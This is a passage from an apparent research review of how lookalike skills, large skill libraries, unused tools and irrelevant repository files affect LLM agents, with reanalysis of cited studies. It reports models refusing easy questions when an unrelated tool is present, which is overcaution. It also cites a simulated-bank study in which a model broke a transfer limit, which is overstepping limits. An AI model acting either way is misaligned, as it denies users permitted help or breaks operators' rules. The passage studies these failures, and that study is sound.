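| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88 | 80 |
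| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32 | 26 |

Five extra files do not make a long list, so most of this loss probably comes from resemblance, although the test mixes both types of distractor. The losses are uneven, and some are tiny. All the scores are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 attempts, so Gemini's two-point loss may be a single task. Gemini's selection score fell much further, from 98 to 78. Zhu and colleagues count a skill as selected as soon as the agent reads its file, so an agent that opened a lookalike, rejected it and then used the right skill would lose selection points but could still succeed.

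### Why a growing library does not isolate number

Li also varied the size of the library from 5 to 200 skills. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to about 20 skills, declined beyond 30 and reached about 20% at 200. Li fitted this curve to the results:

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

N is the number of skills, and α is the accuracy with a small library, about 0.96 to 0.98 here. κ is the library size at which accuracy halves, 83.5 skills for GPT-4o and 91.8 for GPT-4o-mini. The exponent γ sets how steeply accuracy falls. Li calls the result a "phase transition", with stable accuracy up to a critical size and then a sharp drop. The fitted curve falls more gradually, giving GPT-4o-mini an accuracy of roughly 90% at 20 skills, 72% at 50 and 45% at 100.

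The larger problem is that resemblance between skills rose with library size. The skills came from a fixed pool of 200, with five in each of 40 categories, and most libraries were random draws from it. A skill in a library of 20 had on average only 0.4 others from its own category, compared with four in the full pool. Li suggests that the growing number of easily confused pairs explains the decline.

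A rough calculation supports this. A model that always found the right category, however long the list, and then guessed among the skills in it would get an average of one skill right per category across a whole library. Its accuracy would therefore be the number of categories divided by the number of skills.

| Skills in library | Others in the same category (average) | Fitted accuracy, GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy of the guesser |
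|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 90% | 83% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 45% | 39% |
| 200 | 4.0 | 20% | 20% |

The imaginary guesser has no difficulty with long lists, yet its accuracy falls along nearly the same curve as the real model's. The size test is therefore weak evidence that 200 options are too many in themselves. The test also doesn't prove that GPT-4o-mini was guessing. Li wrote each request to fit one skill, and counting which wrong skills the models chose would settle the question.

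Another of Li's experiments comes closer to holding resemblance constant, because every skill had exactly two near-synonyms whatever the size of the library. Choosing from 60 to 120 skills at once, GPT-4o-mini scored about 45% and GPT-4o about 63%. When the models first picked a group and then one of its three members, GPT-4o-mini scored 83 to 85% and GPT-4o about 72%. The shorter list may not fully explain these gains, even the large one for GPT-4o-mini. In the earlier test, that model scored only 37% with 30 skills and two competitors each, so a list two to four times as long did not make it worse. The correct skill also comes first in the second-stage prompt that Li prints. If that was the usual order, a model that tended to pick the first of three similar entries would score higher.

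Zhu and colleagues tested at a much larger scale, adding real skill files until the library held 50,000. They define two thresholds. Selection *degrades* at the first size where F1 is at least 0.10 below the score without distractors and does not recover at larger sizes. It *collapses* when the model almost stops finding the right skills, usually because it selects none of them for at least 80% of requests.

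| Model | Degrades at (distractors) | Collapses at (distractors) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26–27 | 6,400–6,500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45–46 | 35,000–35,500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55–56 | not by 50,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 194–195 | not by 50,000 |

For the two models that reached both thresholds, one threshold is hundreds of times the other, so the claim that a model "handles" 10,000 skills is ambiguous unless the threshold is specified. A model can also avoid collapse and still fail often. With 50,000 distractors, GPT-5.5 failed to select any correct skill for 60% of requests, and Claude Opus 4.7 for 40%.

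The precise sizes are less reliable than they seem. At the largest libraries, the failure and exact-match rates Zhu and colleagues report are all multiples of ten percentage points, which suggests they tested very few requests. If they tested ten, one changed answer could move the average F1 by 0.10, the entire degradation threshold. The models also searched these libraries instead of reading every description, so the test partly measures how well they search. Larger libraries also contained more lookalikes, as Li's did, because the added files were real.

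### Adding only unrelated skills

The effect of the number of options is easier to isolate when none of the added options resembles the right one. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Skill or Skip?* with a model working on multi-step function-calling tasks with a standard library of 18 skills. They added 10, 20 or 50 invented skills for things like calendars, music streaming, shopping and fitness tracking, none of which applied to any task.

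| Skills listed | Task success (%) | Calls to unrelated skills |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 24.2 | none available |
| 28 | 24.2 | 0 of 301 |
| 38 | 25.4 | 5 of 250 |
| 68 | 21.4 | 0 of 263 |

Chen and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-14B that they had trained specifically to decide when a skill is worth calling. It almost never called an unrelated skill, and its success didn't fall until the list was nearly four times its original length. They attribute the final drop of 2.8 points to the extra text, but it might also be chance, since other agents' scores vary by that much between identical runs. They did not repeat the test on the untrained version, so the experiment can't show whether the training kept the model from calling the added skills.

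Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, found similar behaviour in models without such training, except that these models sometimes failed to call any skill. Their agents ran in Claude Code with a library of 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills, which always included the right one plus others chosen at random. Most of the drop in performance came between one skill and ten, especially for weaker models, and the results changed little after that. In libraries of ten or more, nearly all the failures were runs with no skill call. Wrong choices stayed below a few percent and mostly involved skills with broad descriptions, such as "test-driven-development" and "software-architecture".

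This pattern fits neither cause very well. Accuracy should have kept falling from 10 skills to 30 if the models were running out of capacity, and they should have called wrong skills more often if they were confusing lookalikes. Perhaps a library with a single skill acts as a hint, because the only file available is probably the one the task needs, and that hint is gone with ten. The experiment stopped at 30 skills, so it doesn't show what happens with several hundred. ComplexMCP tested tools in that range, and two of its four models largely maintained their performance with more than 300.

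Whether an agent calls a skill also depends heavily on the software around the model. In the main experiment by Han and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the right skill in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex. GPT-5.5 did so in about 97% of runs in both. An agent may therefore miss a skill in a larger library as much because of how the software presents the list as because of the list's length.

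Resemblance can also mislead an agent when none of the options is right. Han and colleagues wrote 53 requests that overlapped with a skill's subject but did not need its procedure. The six models agreed on all but nine. On those nine, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 called the skill most often, typically when someone asked for a document on the skill's subject. The models that were best at following skills they needed tended to be worse at avoiding skills they didn't need. Using a different set of requests, Zhu and colleagues found that most models usually avoided calling unneeded skills.

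### A name on a list, or the whole text

Agent software can list a skill in a line or two of the prompt or load its entire procedure, which the model may start to follow. Studies of "library size" use both arrangements, and results from one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

The amount of text seems to matter little when a model chooses a skill. Li put the full instructions for every skill into the prompt and tested lengths of about 30, 100 and 300 tokens per skill. With 150 skills, the instructions took up roughly 4,500 tokens in the shortest version and 45,000 in the longest. Both GPT models scored about the same at all three lengths. However, the instructions were uniform template text, and the models only had to choose a skill, not use it.

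Quan and Liu (2026), in *EconSkills*, tested agents that looked up figures on live official websites, such as the European Central Bank's exchange rate for a given day. They turned 50 solved tasks into a library of skills, each with navigation steps, advice about the website and checks on the answer. They then placed the full text of selected skills in the prompt of an agent built on gpt-5-mini, which attempted each of 360 tasks once per condition. For 150 of these tasks, the library held a skill from the same family.

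| Skills in the prompt | All tasks (%) | Matching skill exists (%) | No matching skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 44.0 | 16.7 |
| All 50 | 11.4 | 18.0 | 6.7 |
| Five retrieved as most relevant | 28.3 | 48.0 | 14.3 |
| Five chosen at random | 24.4 | 41.3 | 12.4 |

With everything loaded, the agent lost more than half its successes, even on tasks where the right procedure was somewhere in the prompt. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large, but it could explain the loss with five random skills (McNemar's test, p = 0.085). The five retrieved skills helped slightly on tasks with a matching skill and hurt slightly on tasks without one, so they made no difference overall.

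Going from five random skills to all 50 also lengthened the prompt and added conflicting instructions, and Quan and Liu say that they did not separate these effects. Han's agents saw only short descriptions of up to 30 skills, and their performance fell little after the first ten. The text loaded into the prompt is therefore a more likely cause of the decline than the number of skills, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

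A single wrong skill can also lower success, so the harm doesn't depend on having many options. Quan and Liu gave the agent one retrieved skill, warned that it might be outdated, and told the agent to ignore it if it didn't fit the page. On the 210 tasks without a matching skill, success still fell from 16.7% to 11.4%, a difference only just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.043). In some runs, a roughly relevant skill kept the agent on the wrong page after the agent had stopped making progress.

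The form of the text also matters. In a controlled test on 100 new variants of the solved tasks, with three runs each, the correct skill raised the success rate from 41.0% to 49.3%. A raw record of the actions that had solved a sibling task, with its answer removed, lowered the success rate to 7.0%. Agents given the record stopped after about 8 steps on average, compared with 20 without it. The record came from the right website and the right kind of task, but it was full of details specific to the sibling task.

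Loading a skill's full text helps when the task needs that skill. When Han and colleagues put the full text of the right skill in the prompt from the start, models that had rarely opened the file used the skill far more often but followed its procedure no better. Chen and colleagues loaded the full text of a library of ten skills for an agent playing a text-based household game. The agent finished 71.9% of its tasks, compared with 75.8% when it saw only the skills' descriptions and 78.9% when it had no skills.

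Two extra conditions in EconSkills would separate the effect of the number of options from the effect of the amount of text. In one, the agent would see all 50 descriptions but load only the text it asked for, which would remove most of the reading. In the other, it would get only five skills, padded with neutral text to the length of 50.

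## Can a tool that is never called change the answer?

A single tool can change some models' answers even if they never call it. This differs from the trouble caused by long lists and lookalike tools, where a model picks badly among several options. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) offered models one unnecessary tool and found that several of them stopped answering easy questions they had just got right, often without calling the tool.

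### The same question with and without a tool

Paturi and colleagues wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten domains and assigned one tool to each domain. One question in each pair requires the tool. The other is on the same subject, but a model can answer it from what it learned in training. For example, the weather tool looks up current conditions, so a model needs it to report the weather in Paris but not to say which atmospheric layer contains most weather.

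Six models answered the questions that need no tool, under three conditions: with no tool, with the domain's tool available, and with the tool available just after the model had used it for the paired question. The question wording stayed the same, and the models got no instruction to use or avoid the tool. Pooled over all six models, correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool became available.

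| Model | Correct, no tool (%) | Correct, tool available (%) | Correct, after an earlier call (%) | Trials with a call, tool available (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 39.0 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 63.2 | 26.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 16.0 |
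| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 65.2 | 76.0 |

Needless calls can't explain most of Flash-Lite's losses. It called the tool in 39 of its 500 trials and lost 380 correct answers, so it lost at least 341 without calling the tool. The same subtraction for every model gives a total of at least 489 answers lost without a call, out of 1,056. Llama, however, called the tool so often that its calls could account for all its losses. Grok made a needless call in 80 trials and still answered everything correctly.

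Each model saw each question only once per condition, and Paturi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Chance still can't plausibly explain the pooled result, in which 1,056 answers went from right to wrong and only 16 went from wrong to right. For GPT-OSS, the split was 14 to 8, which chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.29 on McNemar's test).

Another weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Flash graded every response, including its own and those of two other Gemini models. But these three models were among the four that lost heavily, so a judge that favoured Gemini models would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

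### A tool read as a boundary

Without a tool, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed. With the weather tool available, it replied that it could provide only weather information. Paturi and colleagues conclude that the model still has the knowledge but treats the tool's scope as a limit on what it may answer.

They find some support in the differences between domains. With the tool available, the median model answered 91% of the measurement questions correctly, but only 37% of those on indefinite integration and 38% of those on geography. They suggest that the loss is greatest when the tool's function is closest to the question, as when a tool for definite integrals is available for a question about an indefinite one. The results fit this explanation only loosely, because a unit converter is very close to "How many metres are in one kilometre?",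 yet measurement was the least affected domain. The converter could also answer that question, although the design requires questions that the tool cannot answer.

Developers had described similar refusals in Google's forum. In the post *Google Gemini not provides response if tools are given*, a user asked Gemini 1.0 Pro who the US president was and got a name. After the user attached a function for multiplying two numbers, the model replied that the available tools lacked the desired functionality. Another post, *Functions and their usage*, reports a refusal to say who James T. Kirk is. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that a tool may cause refusals even when it is unrelated to the question, and that the problem is older than Gemini 2.5.

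An earlier tool call helped the two models that had lost the most. Llama recovered 165 answers and lost 31 new ones, and Flash-Lite recovered 99 and lost 21. Paturi and colleagues also report that the earlier call made Flash and Pro worse, but the evidence for this is weak. Flash lost 81 answers and recovered 64, a difference that chance would produce fairly often (p ≈ 0.18). Pro lost 86 and recovered 74, which is even weaker evidence (p ≈ 0.38).

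### An instruction that restores most answers

Paturi and colleagues then repeated the whole experiment with an instruction added to the system prompt. It describes tools as optional and narrow, says their availability "does not limit your general knowledge", and tells the model to answer directly when the tool doesn't suit the question. They call this a one-sentence instruction, but the version they print has four.

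The table shows results without and with the instruction. The last two columns cover the questions that do need the tool.

| Model | Correct, tool unnecessary (%) | Correct, tool needed (%) | Tool called when needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4 → 64.4 | 78.8 → 95.8 | 85.8 → 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4 → 93.8 | 98.6 → 94.0 | 99.2 → 97.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 → 93.4 | 95.4 → 86.8 | 98.2 → 98.6 |
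| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6 → 95.2 | 84.6 → 79.8 | 94.4 → 72.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0 → 97.6 | 86.0 → 85.4 | 99.6 → 89.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0 → 83.6 | 35.0 → 87.2 | 100.0 → 99.6 |

With the instruction, the six models' average accuracy when the tool was unnecessary rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss. On questions that needed the tool, four of the six models did worse. The case for leaving the instruction out is clearest for GPT-OSS, which had almost nothing to regain and stopped calling the tool in about a fifth of the trials that needed it. Pro lost 8.6 points although it called the tool as often as before, so fewer calls can't explain all of the losses. Llama and Flash-Lite also improved on the questions that needed the tool, and Llama's gain was large enough to raise the six-model average from about 80% to 88%.

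The figures for questions that need a tool are less trustworthy than the others. The judge received the question and the model's response, which provide little basis for checking an answer about, for example, the current temperature in Paris.

Paturi and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the models misread what a tool's presence implies, and that the tool does not disturb their reasoning. That seems plausible, and one short definition is unlikely to affect the models through its length alone. But the instruction also tells models not to refuse, which would reduce refusals whatever their cause.

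### Needless calls

Several other studies from 2026 cover the opposite error, in which the model calls a tool it should have left alone. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) offered five small open models a single tool that could not serve the request. When they paired tools and requests at random, the models called the tool in at most 0.16% of cases. They then chose tools that had the wrong purpose but parameters that matched the request. For example, they paired a question about a game's price on PlayStation with a tool that checks Nintendo Switch games by title and region. The call rate rose to between 10.5% and 41.9% across the models, and reached 90.4% for one model as the number of matching parameters grew. Tests that pick irrelevant tools at random therefore overstate how well models ignore them.

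Needless calls can also lower accuracy, though the evidence is less clear. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) selected school arithmetic problems that each model solved at least half the time without tools, then offered it tools. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 98.0% to 86.5%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose slightly. Some of the drop probably comes from selecting problems this way, as with Shi and colleagues' problems. GPT-5.2 also made about one call per ten problems, enough to account for its loss of about four points, so its result doesn't show harm from an unused tool.

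Models also fail to call tools they need. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a calculator as necessary for a problem if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. By that strict standard, Qwen3-8B called the calculator needlessly on 38% of arithmetic problems, and Llama-3.2-3B failed to call it when it was necessary on 39%.

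An instruction to call tools less often can't fix both errors. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive. For each call this saved per task, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. GPT-OSS also lost accuracy under Paturi's instruction, but less.

Paturi and colleagues also cite a study of policy violations that doesn't support their claim that tools change behaviour even when the model doesn't use them. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) put two older open models in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. With a transfer tool, Llama 3.1 broke the rule or tried to in up to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. Without the tool, it gave no rule-breaking advice. But a model can't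 make a forbidden transfer without the tool.

### What the calling format costs

A model with a tool has to read its definition, format calls to it and work the results into an answer. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure separately how much each of these steps hurts performance on school arithmetic problems. They compared plain step-by-step reasoning with three set-ups, each adding one component: a tool-call-style prompt with no tool, a dummy calculator that returns nothing useful, and a working calculator.

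| Model | Plain reasoning (%) | Tool-style prompt (%) | Dummy calculator (%) | Working calculator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.4 | 84.8 | 30.6 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.4 | 78.6 | 50.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7 | 86.8 | 48.8 | 76.6 |

The differences between neighbouring columns add up to the whole gap:

accuracy with tools − accuracy of plain reasoning = prompt style + calling protocol + computation

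For GPT-4.1-mini, the net change is −4.0 − 37.9 + 27.8 = −14.1 points. Zhang and colleagues call this loss a "tool-use tax" and attribute most of it to the protocol.

The loss from the protocol and the gain from a working calculator are hard to separate. The agent's prompt instructs it to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to compute in its head. If the agent with the dummy calculator had the same prompt, it failed partly because it was relying on a calculator that didn't work, which inflates both the loss and the gain. Combining the two effects avoids this problem. Going from a tool-style prompt to a working calculator then lowers Qwen3-4B's score by 33 points, GPT-4.1-mini's by 10 and Qwen3-32B's by only 3. Most of Qwen3-32B's loss came from the style of the prompt, before it had any tool to call.

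The calculator was mostly unnecessary. Of the problems that models solved with the working calculator but not with the dummy, they also solved 90 to 95% by plain reasoning. On questions that require combining facts from several texts, where the agent had search tools, plain reasoning and tool use differed by only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues describe these results as being about irrelevant but related text, which GPT-4o-mini wrote and they inserted into the problems. They used four kinds: background on the topic, sentences about another person doing something similar, hedged rumours, and paraphrases of the facts, though the paraphrases are redundant rather than irrelevant. The sentences about another person harmed plain reasoning most, lowering scores by 4 to 10 points.

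However, the gap doesn't depend on this text, since it also appears in their results on the unaltered problems. With nothing added, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% with plain reasoning and 75.4% with the calculator, a gap of 17.8 points. Averaged over the four kinds of added text, the gap was 13.2 points. It also narrowed for both Qwen models. Irrelevant text therefore made the calculator look slightly less harmful, mainly by hurting plain reasoning.

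As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier that makes an agent take another tool step when it seems about to answer too early. Combined with a prompt to reflect on the last result, the classifier closed 76% of the gap for Qwen3-4B but only 5% for GPT-4.1-mini.

### From single questions to agents

Paturi and colleagues tested single questions, each with one tool, on five models from 2025 and one from 2024. An agent in the middle of a job has a concrete goal and usually a prompt that tells it to finish, so it may have less reason to decide that a request is out of scope. Evidence from longer tasks is thin, partly because researchers have treated cases where no tool was called as noise. For example, *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) compares agents that operate a desktop computer with and without MCP tools on 309 tasks. The tools helped a reasoning model and hurt a non-reasoning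 one. The analysis of individual domains leaves out those where the agents made no tool calls, on the grounds that changes there reflect only "prompt perturbation and run-to-run variance". Prompt perturbation lowered Flash-Lite's score, so its effect would be worth reporting separately.

When tools help overall, an average can also hide the harm they do. *ReVision* (2026) reports that tools raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B on all six of its image question sets, but the model got some questions wrong with tools that it had answered correctly without them. A second run without tools would show how many correct answers turn wrong even when no tools are provided.

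The software around the model also seems to matter. *AlphaDiana* (2026) removed the tool descriptions from two agent programs, ZeroClaw and OpenCode, and ran Qwen and Kimi models on science and mathematics questions. Without the descriptions, accuracy fell in three of four comparisons with ZeroClaw and rose in three of four with OpenCode. In one OpenCode comparison, Kimi tried 30 competition problems four times each, and its correct attempts rose from 104 to 116 of 120 when the descriptions were removed. However, it solved every problem at least once with the descriptions, and it never solved one of the 30 without them. The instructions that went with the tools were also removed, so either removal could have caused the change.

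## Do irrelevant files in a repository or workspace lower success?

Irrelevant files lower success in some experiments and make no measurable difference in others. A file's text enters the agent's prompt only when the agent opens the file or a search returns part of it, unlike a tool definition that the software sends at every step. The harm therefore depends on how many irrelevant files the agent reads and how long their text stays in the prompt.

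### How a coding agent finds the code to change

A user of Twine, a tool for publishing Python packages, reported that some error messages lacked the "f" prefix that makes Python fill in a variable's value. An agent fixing this bug might start with the report and a way to run shell commands, list the top-level folders, and search the repository for a phrase from one of the faulty messages. The search returns every matching line with its file name. The agent then opens the most likely file, `twine/sdist.py`, changes the faulty lines and runs the tests. If the phrase also appears in the documentation, a test or an old copy of the file, the agent has to decide which of them to open, and whatever it opens stays in its prompt.

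Agents that solve an issue usually read very little of the repository. *REPOMIRAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted the files whose contents an agent saw while solving issues from SWE-Bench Verified. With GPT-5, the agent saw only one file in 53.8% of the issues it solved, and at most three in 88.0%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it saw about four on average. The repositories in SWE-bench, the larger collection behind SWE-Bench Verified, average 3,010 files excluding tests, according to figures quoted in *Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), so four files is roughly one in a thousand. *REPOMIRAGE*'s counts exclude failed runs, in which the agent may have opened more files.

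Irrelevant files can lower success at two stages. While the agent searches for the file it needs, they give it more places to look and may lead it to the wrong one. While it edits the right file, its prompt also contains text it doesn't need. A run can fail at either stage, so an experiment has to hold one stage fixed to measure the effect on the other.

### Editing with the right code in view

Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, tested a model that didn't have to search the repository. The study used the 71 issues in SWE-Bench Verified whose reference fix changes at least two files, except for one whose reference fix failed the tests. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the issue report and code from the files that needed changing, then wrote its edits in a single answer. It got up to two more attempts if an edit didn't match the existing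 text.

The code came in three versions. The first showed whole files. The second kept the parts that the fix changes and reduced the rest to an outline of class structures and function signatures. The third kept only the parts that the fix changes.

| What the model saw | Average length (tokens) | Issues solved (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 25,426 | 19 |
| Code to edit, remainder outlined | 8,629 | 23 |
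| Code to edit, remainder deleted | 6,876 | 25 |

The outline did not beat deletion, contrary to the prediction Sam-Bodden had fixed before the experiment. The outline solved four issues that deletion missed, and deletion solved six that the outline missed (McNemar's test, p = 0.75). Because the two methods' results differed on only ten issues, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from about 12 points worse to 6 points better with the outline. These results make a large benefit from the outline unlikely, but a benefit of a few points is still possible.

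The comparison with whole files is a better test of distraction, because the model then read an extra 18,550 tokens of code from the same files. It solved seven issues with deletion that it failed with whole files, and the reverse happened once (p = 0.07), which hints that the extra code did harm.

That hint is uncertain for two reasons. First, the short versions show in full only the code that the fix changes, so they also reveal where in the file to work. Second, the results are noisy. When Sam-Bodden reran the deletion version with identical prompts and the temperature at zero, the model solved 23 issues instead of 25, and six individual results changed. By comparison, eight results differed between the deletion and whole-file versions. Those eight leaned more heavily in one direction than the six did, but Sam-Bodden does not claim that the extra code hurt performance.

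The reduction in text is much clearer. With whole files, the model was given about 93,700 tokens of code per solved issue, compared with 19,300 when the remainder of the files was deleted. An agent working in a loop might do better than this single-answer model in all three conditions, because it could run the tests, notice a mistake and read more code.

Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 a selection of code from which to write one patch for each of 300 recent issues, each from a different repository. They left the location open, but for each model and issue, every method they compared had roughly the same token budget, except for two reference conditions.

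The paper's own method, CQ2-CARE, asks the model twice which files must change and shows the files listed in both answers, whole and unaltered. It then adds short passages from related files. Retrieval methods rank code by its similarity to the issue report. Compressors start from a larger selection and cut it down. The table shows the percentage of issues solved with some of these methods.

| Code in the prompt | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
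|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Passages that share words with the report | 29.0 | 34.0 |
| Whole files that share words with the report | 34.3 | 34.0 |
| Compressed by LLMLingua-2 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| Compressed by LongCodeZip | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Functions ranked by SweRank, a retriever trained on code issues | 43.0 | 45.0 |
| CQ2-CARE | 43.7 | 46.7 |
| Only the files to edit (reference) | 49.3 | 46.3 |

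Simple retrieval did badly mostly because it missed the right file. In tests with GPT-5.6, methods that match shared words gave the model none of the files it needed to edit on more than a quarter of the issues. For the Twine report, passage retrieval filled the prompt with the repository's blank bug report forms, which are worded much like any bug report. These forms took up space that the needed file should have had, which can make a model fail even if the irrelevant text doesn't distract it.

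Compressors usually kept the right file but changed its text, and a patch that quotes a line incorrectly can't be applied. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of altered text separately by deleting a fifth of the tokens in every line of CQ2-CARE's selections. The share of patches that could be applied fell from 98.0% to 78.7%, and the share of issues solved fell by 9.7 percentage points.

None of these methods isolates the effect of surplus text. Claude's result with CQ2-CARE comes closest. CQ2-CARE's selections averaged 27,100 tokens, compared with 12,200 when the prompt held only the files to edit. Claude solved about the same share of issues with either, even though CQ2-CARE's selections contained only 84% of the files to edit. The extra code caused no visible net harm, but useful passages, such as the definition of a function that the faulty code calls, could have offset a loss from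 distraction.

In another variant, the prompt included every file named in either of the model's two answers, instead of only those named in both. This added 2,300 tokens and raised the share of solved issues by 4.0 points. Generating patches a second time from identical prompts changed between 8.7% and 18.9% of individual results, so a four-point gain is weak evidence by itself. But it is consistent with ComplexMCP's results for tools, where leaving out a necessary tool hurt more than including many unnecessary ones.

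### Unneeded documents over a long series of edits

One study, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), isolated distractor files in editing tasks ranging from accounts to music notation. Its 310 small workspaces span 52 professional fields. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and another 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that no task needs. In the workspace with a non-profit's accounting ledger, the unneeded documents include a chart of accounts and the reimbursement policy.

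Every editing task comes with its reverse. The model might split the ledger into one file per expense category, then merge those files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so the researchers could measure damage without writing a correct answer for each task:

score after k edits = similarity between the original document and the version after k/2 round trips

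Each field has its own program that computes the similarity from the content, so 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter in a recipe, for example, count as equal. The researchers chained ten round trips (20 edits) and ran four OpenAI models with and without the unneeded documents.

| Model | After 2 edits, with distractors | After 2 edits, without | After 20 edits, with distractors | After 20 edits, without |
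|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 71.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 93.4 | 66.1 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 94.1 | 60.5 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 49.5 | 52.3 |

After two edits, the distractors made little difference to any model except GPT-5.1. After 20 edits, all four models scored 2.8 to 8.4 points higher without the distractors. The scores measure how much of a document the model preserved, so they aren't success rates.

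GPT-4.1 did slightly better with distractors after two, four and eight edits, according to figures from Laban and colleagues, although they report that removing distractors helped every model at every stage. They also describe the harm as compounding, and the gap between scores with and without distractors did widen over most of the series for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.1, the gap had reached 6.1 points after six edits and was only 6.5 after 20, which looks more like an early loss that the model never recovered. A test of two edits would have missed most of the effect in three of the four models, so test length matters even if "compounding" is too strong a word.

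The distractors account for a minority of the loss. GPT-5.4 lost 28.5 points with them and 22.2 without them, so removing them eliminated about a fifth of its loss, compared with about a twentieth for GPT-4.1. Removing the distractors also made the prompt several times shorter, so the comparison can't separate the effect of irrelevance from the effect of length.

The models in this comparison had no tools and received every document in the prompt, which is harsher than letting an agent choose what to open. In a separate experiment, Laban and colleagues gave the same four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and the models read only 7% to 22% of the distractor files. Reading so few probably reduces the harm from distractors, but the models did worse overall with tools than without them. GPT-5.4's score after 20 edits, for example, was 71.5 without tools and 68.3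 with them. The researchers note that their agent software was basic.

### Searching a larger repository

If irrelevant files make the search harder, agents should fail more often in large repositories. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) looked for such patterns in 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories. One agent, built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted each task about five times on average. It solved half of the tasks on every attempt and failed about a third every time.

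The study described each task with 54 measurements that can be computed without an AI model. Some concern the reference fix, such as how many separate places it changes, and others concern the wording of the request. Fourteen concern the repository, including its number of files, the number and depth of its folders, and how many file names occur more than once. Duplicate names matter because an agent searching for `utils.py` may find six files with that name.

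The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict whether the agent would solve a task at least once. They measured its accuracy with the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen unsolved one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

| Measurements used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Wording of the request | 0.599 |
| Repository | 0.839 |
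| Reference fix | 0.846 |
| Repository and reference fix | 0.861 |
| All | 0.863 |

Repository measurements alone predict success nearly as well as measurements of the reference fix do. In the combined model, the three strongest predictors all describe the fix: the number of deleted lines, the number of separate changes and the distance between those changes. The number of top-level folders comes fourth, with well under half the weight of the strongest predictor. The AUC for the repository measurements as a group doesn't show how much duplicate names contribute.

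Comparing large and small repositories gives much weaker evidence about the effect of irrelevant files than an experiment that adds them. Large repositories differ from small ones in many other ways. They may have older code, stricter tests and bugs that involve more components, and any of these could make their tasks harder. If these differences explain the difficulty, deleting every unneeded file from a large repository would leave its tasks about as hard as before.

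Another problem is that the researchers split their data by task. They held back a fifth of the tasks to test the predictions, but the average repository supplied about 29 tasks, so most repositories in the test set probably appeared in the training set too. A repository's exact file count, size and folder depth nearly identify it, so the model could learn that a particular project is difficult even if file count has no effect on difficulty. Testing only on repositories kept out of the training set would have shown how much of the 0.839 remains without this overlap.

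Al-Haque and Johnson note that the importance of repository size may reflect how this one agent navigates, and that an agent that finds files differently might be less sensitive to it. A paired test would compare results on a task's original repository with results on a copy that has unrelated folders or duplicate names added.

### Needing more files is different from having more

Li and colleagues made three changes to each repository in SWE-Bench Verified without altering how the programs work. All three changes are around the file that the fix has to edit.

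- They replaced direct imports, the lines in which one file names the code it uses from elsewhere, with a chain of four intermediate files.
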